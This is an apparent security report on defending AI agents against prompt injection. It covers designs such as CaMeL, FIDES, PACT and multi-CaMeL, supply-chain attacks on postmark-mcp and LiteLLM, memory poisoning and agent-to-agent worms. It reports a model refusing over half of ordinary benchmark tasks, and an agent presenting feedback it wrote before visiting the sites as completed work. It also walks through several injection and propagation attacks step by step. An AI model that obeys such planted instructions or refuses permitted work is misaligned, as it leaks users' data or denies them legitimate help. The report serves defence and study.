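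3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Where a step involves understanding untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter records which sources each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the inputs against the company's policy and refuses the call if they break it.

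The program might look like this in simplified form:

```
letters    = read_cover_letters(post = 14)
comparison = ask_quarantined_model("Compare these applicants", letters)
manager    = look_up_hiring_manager(post = 14)
send_email(to = manager, body = comparison)
```

If a cover letter contains a request for other candidates' salary offers, the quarantined model may copy that request into the comparison. But the program never reads salary offers, and it takes the email address from the company's directory. At worst, the hiring manager receives a strange or misleading comparison.

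The policy covers cases the fixed program does not. If the recruiter asks the agent to reply to each applicant at the address in their letter, the program has to take the address from untrusted data. A policy could allow the agent to send that address a message containing only the interview time, and block any message containing information from confidential records.

The program may also contain branches, such as "if the applicant has a nursing licence, send an invitation; otherwise, send a rejection". A false claim in the letter can then determine which message the agent sends, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. Branch steering does not break the design's main guarantee, because the planning model wrote both branches before anyone read the letter.

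The enforcing software can have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two in CaMeL, as Peters-Gill and colleagues explain. One involves branches the program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a value to "reject" and changes it to "invite" only if the letter mentions a licence. If the letter doesn't mention one, the interpreter never runs the change, so the value keeps its trusted label even though the letter determined it. The other gap arises because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a program fails can depend on private data, so a series of retries can reveal some of that data.

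### Information-flow control

Information-flow control is an older idea in computer security, and CaMeL uses a version of it. Every piece of data carries labels that state how far the system can trust it and who may read it. When software combines two pieces, x and y, it combines the labels as well:

people who may read the result = (readers of x) ∩ (readers of y)

people who may have influenced the result = (writers of x) ∪ (writers of y)

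For example, suppose the recruiter and the hiring manager are allowed to read the applications, while the recruiter and the head of HR are allowed to read the salary offers. Only the recruiter may read a summary based on both, so software would stop an agent from sending it to the hiring manager, whether because of an attack or by mistake.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies these labels to an ordinary agent loop. Its planning model chooses one step at a time and can see trusted results as they arrive, whereas CaMeL's commits to a program at the start. FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names. The model can open one, but its whole context then counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tools from then on.

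FIDES also lets the planning model get limited information from untrusted data without reading it. For example, the quarantined model can read an email and answer "Does this email ask for a meeting?" with only yes or no. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit an email address or a new instruction into it. A company can reasonably use such an answer to decide whether the agent books a meeting, but it would be a poor basis for approving a payment.

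On AgentDojo, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. The benchmark's checker counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found no real breach. They had labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test therefore shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company has to assign its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

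FIDES guarantees that secret data will not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, but the guarantee doesn't cover what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent sends one of two harmless messages depending on whether a salary exceeds £50,000, an observer who knows the rule can tell whether it does. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would stop the agent from doing almost anything publicly visible after reading private data. Garby and colleagues are less comfortable with it and argue that such leaks can become efficient in systems where text can act as both data and instructions.

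### Checking each argument by its role

Untrusted data can be acceptable in one argument (input) of a tool call and unsafe in another. A cover letter may legitimately supply the content of an email to the hiring manager, but it should not determine the recipient. Blocking every email influenced by a cover letter would stop the recruiter's ordinary request, but allowing all of them would let an applicant redirect the message.

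*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes PACT, a system that gives each argument one of six roles. Destinations, commands and credentials carry authority, so they need a trusted source. Content, such as the text of a message, may come from outside. The other two roles cover arguments that select an object or change how a tool behaves. PACT tracks sources across steps, so text from a web page does not become trusted by passing through a file. In a controlled test, turning off this tracking reduced the share of attacks blocked from 100 to 80 percent.

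CaMeL's policies can examine individual arguments in a tool call. FIDES can too, and Costa and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted message text. Fan and colleagues therefore overstate how much PACT differs when they say that both systems can judge only a whole call. PACT is more distinctive in assigning the roles automatically from tool descriptions, which would save a company from writing a rule for every argument.

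The three designs also differ in how they know where a value came from:

| Design | When the model chooses actions | Who reads untrusted data | How the software knows a value's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Before the task begins | The quarantined model | The interpreter carried out every step that produced it |
| FIDES | One step at a time | The quarantined model, or the planning model at the cost of later permissions | Labels travel with the data and with the conversation |
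| PACT | One step at a time | The agent's main model | Software infers it by matching text, applying rules and asking a language model |

PACT's weak point is inferring sources and roles. It made no errors on 17 test scenarios when these were supplied correctly by hand. When it inferred them automatically for 20 real MCP tools, it identified the right role 87.1 percent of the time and the right source 77.4 percent. It leans towards caution when unsure, but the guarantee depends on labels never making data look more trustworthy than it is.

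Its results on the full AgentDojo benchmark are encouraging about usefulness but provide little evidence about security. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 59.8 percent of tasks without a defence, 46.4 percent with PACT and 30.9 percent with CaMeL. Both defences scored 100 percent for security on the three strongest models tested. But two of those models had scored 96.3 percent with no defence, which matches resisting 26 of the 27 injection tasks, so the defences had little room to improve their security.

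### What false data can still do

These designs all limit which actions untrusted data can cause, but none checks whether the data is true. Like narrow permissions, they still allow an authorised email with false content to reach the hiring manager. A planted sentence could also make the quarantined model return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues note. A company could require trusted data for the email's content too, but then the agent could no longer summarise cover letters.

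The danger is greater when the user asks the agent to take something important from an outside document. Suppose she tells it to pay a supplier's invoice. If the agent takes the account number from the invoice, a forged invoice can redirect the payment without changing the agent's plan. The software can use labels to track that the number is untrusted, but not to check whether it is correct. The company needs to compare the number with another source, such as the account details it verified when it first hired the supplier.

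Fan and colleagues add a case that a check on arguments misses. A planted instruction may lead an agent to use a harmful tool with inputs that all come from trusted sources. For example, the agent might delete the shortlist for post 14, using a post number that came from the recruiter. CaMeL would prevent this if the original program had no deletion step, but PACT would need a separate rule about which tools the task may use.

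### What the separation costs

A planning model that can't see untrusted data may lack information it needs. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks across AgentDojo's four workplaces. When the researchers added labels and policies to the same agent, the average fell to 42 percent, because one untrusted result could block many later actions. FIDES, which hides such results in variables, raised the average to 50 percent.

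Some of the tasks were lost because the model made mistakes with an unfamiliar way of working. GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls that tainted its context. The reasoning model o1 used the variables better and completed 68 percent of tasks in the travel workplace with FIDES, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4o. Both models are old now, and current ones would probably lose fewer tasks.

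A better model cannot recover all of the losses, though. In 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the agent finds along the way. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. In the recruiting system, an instruction like "Deal with whatever the applicants have asked for" would pose the same problem. The company can list the requests it is willing to handle, such as moving an interview or confirming receipt, have the quarantined model choose from that list, and send anything else to a recruiter.

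The designs also take work to set up. Someone has to label the data sources and write policies. They also have to document the format of every tool's results, because CaMeL's planning model writes code to process results it has not seen. Tallam and Miller add that running two models slows the agent down.

### Why protecting each agent separately is not enough

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and its protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. They planted a sentence in the database that asked for applicants' details to be sent to an outside email address. A user then asked the orchestrator to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack.

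1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that would get the information from the database agent, summarise it and ask the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent ran its query and returned the records, including the planted sentence. Its planning model never saw them.
3. The orchestrator's interpreter held the records as untrusted data and had the quarantined model summarise them. The planted request survived in the summary.
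4. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary into a sentence beginning "Send this summary to Julie via Slack" and passed the whole text to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent treated that text as its user's request. Its planning model read the planted sentence as part of the request and wrote a program with two actions, one sending the summary to Julie and the other emailing it to the outsider.

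The attack did not change the programs that the orchestrator and the database agent ran, and the notification agent also followed its own program. But CaMeL trusts whatever arrives as the user's request, and in this system the notification agent's request came from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data loses its untrusted label as it passes from one agent to the next.

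The researchers had set no security policies. A policy requiring the recipient's address to come from a trusted source would probably not have helped, because the notification agent's interpreter would have received the address in its user's instruction. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have blocked the email regardless of where the address came from.

Running CaMeL in each agent does stop some attacks on multi-agent systems. In the OMNI-LEAK attack described earlier, a sentence in a public table made the database agent query a private table. A database agent running CaMeL decides on its queries before it reads the public table, so the sentence cannot add another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the attack five times and it never succeeded. Five attempts are weak evidence on their own, but the result is what would be expected from the design.

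### When control-flow integrity carries over

Control flow is the choice and order of an agent's actions. Peters-Gill and colleagues say that an agent or a system has control-flow integrity if it can follow only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan may include branches, and data may select among them but not add new ones. CaMeL is meant to give a single agent this property.

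They then ask when a system inherits control-flow integrity from its agents. They consider hierarchies in which a parent agent calls child agents as tools, each child has one parent, and only the top agent talks to the user. They assume that an agent can call any of its tools and return the result, and that it can use one tool's result in its request to another. Under these assumptions, a system of two or more agents lacks this property if any tool returns untrusted data.

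The proof covers two cases. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a child, some request will lead it to call the tool and put the result into its instructions to the child. If the agent has a parent, some request will lead the parent to ask the agent for the tool's result and then call the agent again with that result in the instructions. In both cases, an agent's planning model receives untrusted text as a trusted request.

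The guarantee carries over only if the system has just one agent, none of its tools returns untrusted data, or something prevents agents from putting tool results into each other's instructions. The recruiting system could meet only the last condition. The proof shows only that some request opens the gap. If the recruiter asks just for the number of applicants, for example, the orchestrator may never pass the applicants' words to another agent as an instruction.

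### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues propose an extension called multi-CaMeL that closes the gap by splitting each message between agents into two parts. Here is the orchestrator's last step in the original design and in the new one:

```
# CaMeL in each agent
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie: " + summary)

# multi-CaMeL
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the stored summary to Julie on Slack",
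    variables = { "summary": summary })
```

The notification agent's planning model reads only the message. Its program can fetch the summary and attach it to the Slack post without the planning model reading the summary.

The orchestrator's model has instructions to put tool results among the variables, but security does not depend on the model following them, because the interpreter rejects any call whose message contains something derived from a tool result. The interpreter also preserves each variable's record of sources and permitted readers, so the receiving agent can enforce the same policies as the sender.

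Under this rule, trusted text alone determines what each child agent plans. The agents' plans combine into one system-wide plan that depends only on the user's original request and other trusted information. This argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency correctly. Multi-CaMeL builds on CaMeL's interpreter and inherits its problem with untaken branches, so the current software may not fully provide the protocol's guarantee. It avoids the other leak because it does not retry failed programs.

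### The tests of multi-CaMeL

The researchers tested five models in three conditions: without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent and with multi-CaMeL. They measured usefulness on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. They excluded 29 tasks that no agent could complete as written, leaving 112.

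To test security, they adapted AgentDojo into MultiAgentDojo by dividing each workplace's tools among two to four agents and adding an orchestrator. The office suite, for example, has separate agents for email, the calendar and files. The table shows the share of the 97 ordinary tasks that each system completed without an attack, and the share of 949 attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks: no CaMeL | Tasks: CaMeL in each agent | Tasks: multi-CaMeL | Attacks: no CaMeL | Attacks: CaMeL in each agent | Attacks: multi-CaMeL |
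|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

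Running CaMeL in each agent stopped nearly all of these attacks, cutting their success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. About nine attacks in 4,745 runs still succeeded, all of them on GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters-Gill and colleagues examined these and found boundary laundering in each. In one run, the user had asked for feedback on two people's websites, and the orchestrator pasted a page containing a planted instruction into its message to the Slack agent, which then sent a malicious link to someone else. None of these attacks worked against multi-CaMeL, which is good evidence that it fixes the weakness it was designed to address.

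Multi-CaMeL may add more security than the small gap suggests, because the attacks were fixed texts that did not target the boundary between agents. An attacker who knew about the weakness would target it, as the researchers did in their demonstration. Even for the same kind of attack, 949 failed attempts against any one model are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results cannot be used to compare the defences. The researchers warn against reading that score as general robustness.

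The loss in usefulness is easier to see. On AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the average share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. On MultiAgentDojo, the further loss from multi-CaMeL was almost 9 points, or about a fifth of the tasks that agents with CaMeL had completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further loss modest for the strongest models. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, which lost one point on MultiAgentDojo and gained one on AssetOpsBench. GPT-5.5 lost about 7 points on MultiAgentDojo and 3 on AssetOpsBench. With roughly 100 tasks per benchmark, differences of this size could be due to chance.

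Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even though there was no attack, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The 52 must include refusals in the runs with CaMeL, because the model completed 67 of the tasks without CaMeL. Of the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1 percent without CaMeL and 84.4 percent with either version of CaMeL.

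Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. A program can't add a step when a result requires one, and it can miss a result that is subtly wrong. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested equipment or dates and returned something close instead, and its parent continued without detecting the substitution. In recruiting, this would be like comparing the applicants for post 13 when the recruiter had asked about post 14.

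A task can also count as completed when its output is poor. In the published multi-CaMeL run of the website task, the orchestrator program's feedback praised both sites' design or writing in sentences the planning model had written before anything visited the sites. The program used one page only to find an email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues present this as a completed task, and no hostile text got through, but the feedback was invented. A company testing such a system should read some of the output as well as count completions.

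### Why the result covers only hierarchies

Multi-CaMeL relies on every agent having one parent whose instructions it can trust. If two agents can call the same child, the child must start each call with no memory of earlier conversations, because that memory may contain untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the protocol could be extended to this case.

Other arrangements are harder to secure. Agents that talk as equals have no single parent to supply trusted instructions. When they communicate through a queue or a shared file, no call keeps instructions separate from data. In a loop, the same information may return to an agent several times. In the recruiting system, the result would not cover a note that one agent writes into a candidate's record for another to read next week, or messages from an outside agency's agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest as a general rule for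 all such systems that information should never become more trusted just because it has passed from one agent to another. How to enforce this rule outside hierarchies remains an open question.

### Use in mainstream products

Some mainstream products now include parts of these designs, mostly as experimental features that developers have to switch on. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES is available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Once enabled, FIDES by default hides untrusted results from the main model and sends them to a quarantined model when the agent needs to process them. If a call would break the policy, FIDES can block it or ask a person to approve it.

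GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental setting that tracks labels and checks some tool calls, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*. The setting does not yet cover every tool. GitHub's MCP server can also label the data it returns as untrusted if it comes from a public repository and trusted if it comes from a private one.

A company that adopts these features should check the default labels first. Agent Framework treats unlabeled tool results as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label the tool that reads cover letters gets no protection from those letters. GitHub's rule would also fail for a database like the recruiting company's, which is private but full of text written by strangers.

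The agent in Google's Chrome browser includes a User Alignment Critic, a separate model that can veto each proposed action. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) says that the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. It receives a description of the action but no raw web content. The model that plans the actions still reads web pages, though, and Parker acknowledges that this makes it inherently vulnerable to planted instructions. A hostile page may therefore have shaped the plan before the critic checks it, whereas CaMeL settles the plan before anything reads the page. Chrome also has some fixed rules, including one that limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, which makes it harder to leak data the way EchoLeak did.

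## Check tools, skills and stored memory before agents rely on them

CaMeL and similar designs protect an agent from the material it reads while working, but they depend on its tool descriptions and software being trustworthy. Suppose the recruiting company adds a tool that converts CVs to plain text. An outside developer wrote its description and code, and may release a new version next week. The agents also save notes for later sessions, and a note based on a stranger's text may eventually look like the company's own information.

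### Instructions in a tool description

A malicious tool description can include an instruction unrelated to the tool. The CV converter's description, for example, might include an instruction to copy an outside address on every email. The agent could obey it without calling the converter, because the agent reads the description whenever the tool is available. A reviewer who read only the converter's code would miss the instruction.

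Approving a tool's description at installation may not protect a company for long. An MCP server sends its descriptions when an agent connects, so whoever runs a remote server can change one later without the company installing anything.

Skills are harder to review because they consist mainly of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so the reviewer has to judge whether each one serves the skill's stated purpose. If a skill tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page, the page's author can change them after the review.

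### postmark-mcp

A tool can also change after a company has approved it. Postmark, an email delivery service, has an official MCP server on GitHub. A developer copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Versions up to 1.0.15 worked normally. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the theft, version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email the tool sent.

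The model called the tool with the right recipient and message, and the tool's code then added the second address. An interpreter that checked the call's inputs would have approved them.

Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* says that the developer first published the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, two days later. The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) also dates that version to 17 September. These dates don't support Koi's account that the tool was legitimate for months before it became malware.

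The scale of the theft is unclear. Koi guessed that 1,500 downloads a week meant about 300 active organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts total downloads at just over 1,643. Neither download count measures how many people sent email with the tool.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Several agent frameworks depend on it, and the machines that run it often hold valuable passwords and keys. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published malicious versions after breaking into Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the attack:

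1. On 27 February, an attacker stole an access token from the Trivy project.
2. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The attacker kept some access.
3. On 19 March, TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
4. LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious scanner, which stole the token for publishing on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python packages.
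5. On 24 March, TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both contained code to steal passwords and keys.

Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's account is more credible because PyPI quarantined the package itself, and it received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. The download rates are fairly close, at about 1,020 a minute for FutureSearch and 780 for PyPI, so the longer period explains most of the difference in the totals.

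Download counts can overstate the number of victims, because one company's automated builds may download a package many times. The security company CloudSEK found that the attack had collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations, as Krebs (2026) reports in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*.

### Was the attacker an AI agent?

The evidence suggests that people carried out the LiteLLM attack, although OWASP's 2026 review of agent security attributes it to hackerbot-claw, an autonomous bot. Help Net Security's summary of the review adds that the bot needed no human direction after launch. But TeamPCP's hackers told Forbes that they had found LiteLLM's publishing keys and released the infected versions. Martin (2026) reports in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* that Australian police charged two men in August, accusing them of being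 "principal participants" in the group. The charges remain allegations and do not establish who uploaded the LiteLLM versions.

Hackerbot-claw's part in the February theft is less certain. The bot described itself as a security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. SC Media reports an analysis by the security company StepSecurity that names Trivy as the bot's worst-hit target. OpenSourceMalware also blames the bot for the theft but says nobody has confirmed a link between the bot and TeamPCP. However, Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, has an online tracker, ramimac, that labels the claim that the bot compromised Trivy as false.

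An AI agent may therefore have stolen the first token, but there is no good evidence that one ran the whole operation. TeamPCP automated much of its work and redirected 76 of Trivy's version labels within seconds, but an ordinary script can do that.

### A false fact in memory

The security company Forcepoint used a travel assistant to demonstrate how planted text can return from an agent's memory in a later session, as ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes:

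1. The attacker publishes a web page that looks like emergency travel advice and contains hidden text.
2. The assistant's browser tool downloads the page, and another program extracts the text for the model. The extracted text no longer shows which parts were hidden.
3. The assistant saves the attacker's claim about a travel provider as a trusted fact.
4. In a later session, the user asks for travel advice, and the assistant retrieves the claim and recommends the fake provider.

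A poisoned memory can look like an ordinary fact. For example, a cover letter might claim that a certain agency has already checked its applicants' references. If the database agent saves this as a fact about the agency, a recruiter may skip a reference check months later. A filter that looks for planted instructions could easily miss the claim.

ITPro's article gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. A useful test would separately measure how often the agent saves the false claim and how often it later relies on it. Suppose an agent saves the claim on 20 percent of visits to the page and, after saving it, repeats it in 40 percent of relevant answers. Each visit then has an 8 percent chance of corrupting a particular later answer, but an almost 20 percent chance of corrupting at least one of ten relevant answers, if the answers are independent.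 In this example, nearly every saved claim eventually corrupts an answer, so the best place to stop the attack is before the agent saves the claim.

### Which check stops which attack

The table shows how eight checks would have affected the three cases. "Partly" means the check would have worked only under certain conditions or would only have limited the damage.

| Check | postmark-mcp | LiteLLM | Travel assistant |
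|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Partly | Partly | No |
| Pinned versions | Partly | Yes | No |
| Signatures | Partly | Partly | No |
| Review of descriptions and code | Yes, if repeated for each version | Partly | No |
| Sandboxed trial | Yes, if repeated for each version | Partly | No |
| Rule for writing to memory | No | No | Yes |
| Expiry of memories | No | No | Partly |
| Deletion | Partly | Partly | Partly |

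### Inventory and pinned versions

An inventory lists every tool, package, skill and memory store, with its version, its publisher and the credentials it can access. For postmark-mcp, an inventory could have shown that an individual developer had published a package the company thought came from Postmark.

The list also has to include software that other software installs. Callum McMahon, the FutureSearch researcher who reported the malware in LiteLLM, hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM; a plugin for his code editor had installed it. He noticed the malware only because a bug in it overloaded his computer. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them allowed the malicious versions. A list would have helped a company find out quickly whether it needed to replace its keys, though it would not have blocked those versions.

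Pinning means installing one exact version until somebody approves another. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, pinned its dependencies and escaped the attack. Pinning Trivy to a safe version could have prevented the theft of the publishing token. Pinning postmark-mcp would have protected people who already had a clean version, but anyone who first installed it after 17 September could have pinned the malicious one.

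Pinning only a version number gives weak protection, because someone may be able to attach that number to different code, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's version labels. A lock file solves this by also recording a hash, a short fingerprint of each approved file. A lock file made before the LiteLLM attack would have protected against it, because it would have specified an older version and its hash. OpenSourceMalware says that hash verification did not protect against the attack, which is true of the hashes inside the malicious packages, because the attackers had generated those themselves. According to a July notice quoted by Willison, PyPI has closed a related gap by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

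A company can also wait before installing new versions. PyPI suggests a delay, for example three days, which would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM. The delay helps only if someone else finds the problem in time. PyPI recommends an exception for urgent security fixes. A three-day wait would also leave users of the fastest project in OWASP's survey about nine releases behind, because that project released an update every eight hours on average.

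### Signatures and review

A valid signature on a file shows who signed it, but not that the file is safe. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the malicious version too, so checking signatures would have helped only if the company had required one from Postmark itself. In the LiteLLM attack, TeamPCP had a genuine publishing token, so PyPI accepted the uploads.

An attestation is a signed statement of how a package was built and from what source code. The malicious LiteLLM versions did not come from the project's normal build process, so a user who required an attestation from that process would have rejected them. However, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, the PyPI feature that supports such attestations, only after the attack, so until then this requirement would have blocked the legitimate versions too.

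Trusted Publishers also replaces stored publishing tokens with short-lived ones, but attackers can steal those too. Hackread reports that in May, TeamPCP hijacked short-lived identity tokens to poison more than 400 packages on npm and PyPI.

Reviewers should read a tool's description as well as its code, and question any sentence about other tools, files or credentials. Software outside the model can store the approved description and disable the tool if the text changes. This would stop a remote server from quietly adding an instruction after approval.

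For code, the reviewer needs to examine the package that the company will install. The malicious LiteLLM code was never in the project's public repository, so reviewing the repository would not have found it. Comparing the package with the repository would have exposed the extra code, and LiteLLM later used this method to check its older releases. With postmark-mcp, comparing versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have shown the added line.

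### Trying components in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a team can run a new component with fake data and credentials. To test a tool description, the team can give an agent the same tasks with and without the new tool and check whether its calls to the other tools change.

The trial has to use the feature that contains the attack. LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran its malicious code during installation, but 1.82.7 ran it only when a program loaded the proxy component. For postmark-mcp, the team would have needed to send a test email and inspect the full request. A list of the servers the tool contacted would probably have looked normal, because the extra address was part of an email sent through Postmark. Even a careful trial can miss code that waits several weeks before doing harm.

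Isolation should therefore continue after the trial. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that all the steps in its build process shared one environment, so the scanner had access to the publishing credentials. They are now separating tests, security scans and publishing. If they had done this earlier, the malicious scanner could still have run but would not have found the publishing token.

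### Deciding what an agent may remember

Forcepoint proposes giving each new memory a risk score before the agent saves it. Software could then reject or quarantine risky entries, mark them as untrusted or ask the user to confirm them. But as with other filters, an attacker can keep rewording a false claim until it passes.

A rule based on where information comes from is harder to evade. The agent could save preferences that the user states directly, but only designated staff could add suppliers, support contacts or approval procedures. Anything from a web page, email or cover letter would stay labeled as untrusted in memory, and software would treat it as cautiously when the agent retrieved it as when it first arrived. This rule would have stopped the travel assistant from saving the fake provider as a trusted fact. However, the assistant would learn less on its own, and staff would have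 to maintain the trusted entries.

Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can do harm. Forcepoint warns that false information may resurface months later. A 30-day limit would prevent that, but the agent could still repeat the information during those 30 days. The limit should run from when the agent first read the information. Otherwise, an agent that re-saves a note after each use could keep it indefinitely.

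To delete a false memory completely, the company also has to remove any summaries or notes based on it. This is much easier if each entry records its source, because staff can then find everything that came from the same page.

Deleting software from a public registry does not remove it from users' machines. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, but Koi points out that installed copies would keep forwarding emails. LiteLLM's users had to remove the package and also replace every credential on the affected machines, because the stolen keys still worked.

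Those replacements need careful timing. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation of its mistake. Aqua left some old credentials active for a few days while it issued new ones, so the attacker could have used an old token to steal the new ones.

### What OWASP's advisory counts show

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Its 2026 review, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, links real flaws and breaches to nearly every category of risk. Help Net Security reports that the review tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of which are coding agents, and names the five with the most security advisories (public notices of known flaws):

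| Project | Type | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 22 |
| AutoGPT | General agent framework | 15 |
| Dify | Workflow and application platform | 13 |
| Roo-Code | Coding agent | 11 |

The table gives only limited support for Help Net Security's conclusion from the review that coding agents are at the centre of the problem. The two coding agents account for 33 of the 118 advisories, or 28 percent, while n8n alone accounts for 48 percent. Coding agents also make up more than half of the surveyed projects, so they would appear often even if they were no more vulnerable than other agents.

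Advisory counts are a poor measure of risk. A popular project attracts more researchers, and a project that investigates and publishes its flaws will have more advisories than one that fixes them quietly. Counts also give minor and serious problems the same weight. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) counts as one advisory, though it covers both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which people downloaded more than 119,000 times. Some weaknesses may never get an advisory, such as a company's decision to let its agent save facts from any web page.

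Advisories are more useful for checking the components a company already runs. With an accurate inventory, staff can see whether a new advisory affects a version they use and how quickly the developers released a fix.

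## Limit what one compromised agent can do to the others

Checking tools and memories makes a hijacking less likely, but a hijacked agent can still pass the planted instruction to others, as the database agent did with the cover letter's request for salary offers. That request only had to reach the notification agent. An instruction that includes a command for every reader to repeat it can keep spreading, for instance through a note that a screening agent saves and other agents read the next week.

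The instruction keeps spreading only if each new agent reads it, follows it and reproduces it in a form that works on the next reader. If an agent leaves the instruction out of its summary of the letter, the instruction spreads no further through that agent, even if the letter misled the agent in other ways.

Greshake and colleagues anticipated in 2023 that one compromised agent could compromise others, and two 2024 projects demonstrated it. Morris II spread self-copying text between email assistants that retrieved old messages when drafting new ones. Prompt Infection passed such text directly between models in a connected system. Both used models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

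### Tests on agents from 2026

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an instruction could spread between agents running on OpenClaw. A trial succeeded if the target saved the instruction in its permanent configuration, carried out a test action after a restart and then passed the instruction on. Across five models and 2,250 trials, 63 percent succeeded, from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. The hijacked agent could try up to three times to persuade its target, which raised the success rate with Kimi-K2.5 from 22 percent on the first attempt to 40 percent overall.

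The researchers also followed chains of up to five hops, where one hop is the passage from one agent to the next:

| How the instruction travelled | Success at each hop | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| A recommended skill | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| A message that each agent wrote out again | 74% | 3.0 hops |

If the hops were independent, the skill would complete five hops about 82 percent of the time and the rewritten message about 22 percent. The message became vaguer and less authoritative as each model rewrote it, while the web page and the skill stayed the same no matter how many agents recommended them.

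These tests used default settings and quiet channels with no people watching. Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly, because ordinary messages would compete for the agents' attention and a person might notice the strange requests.

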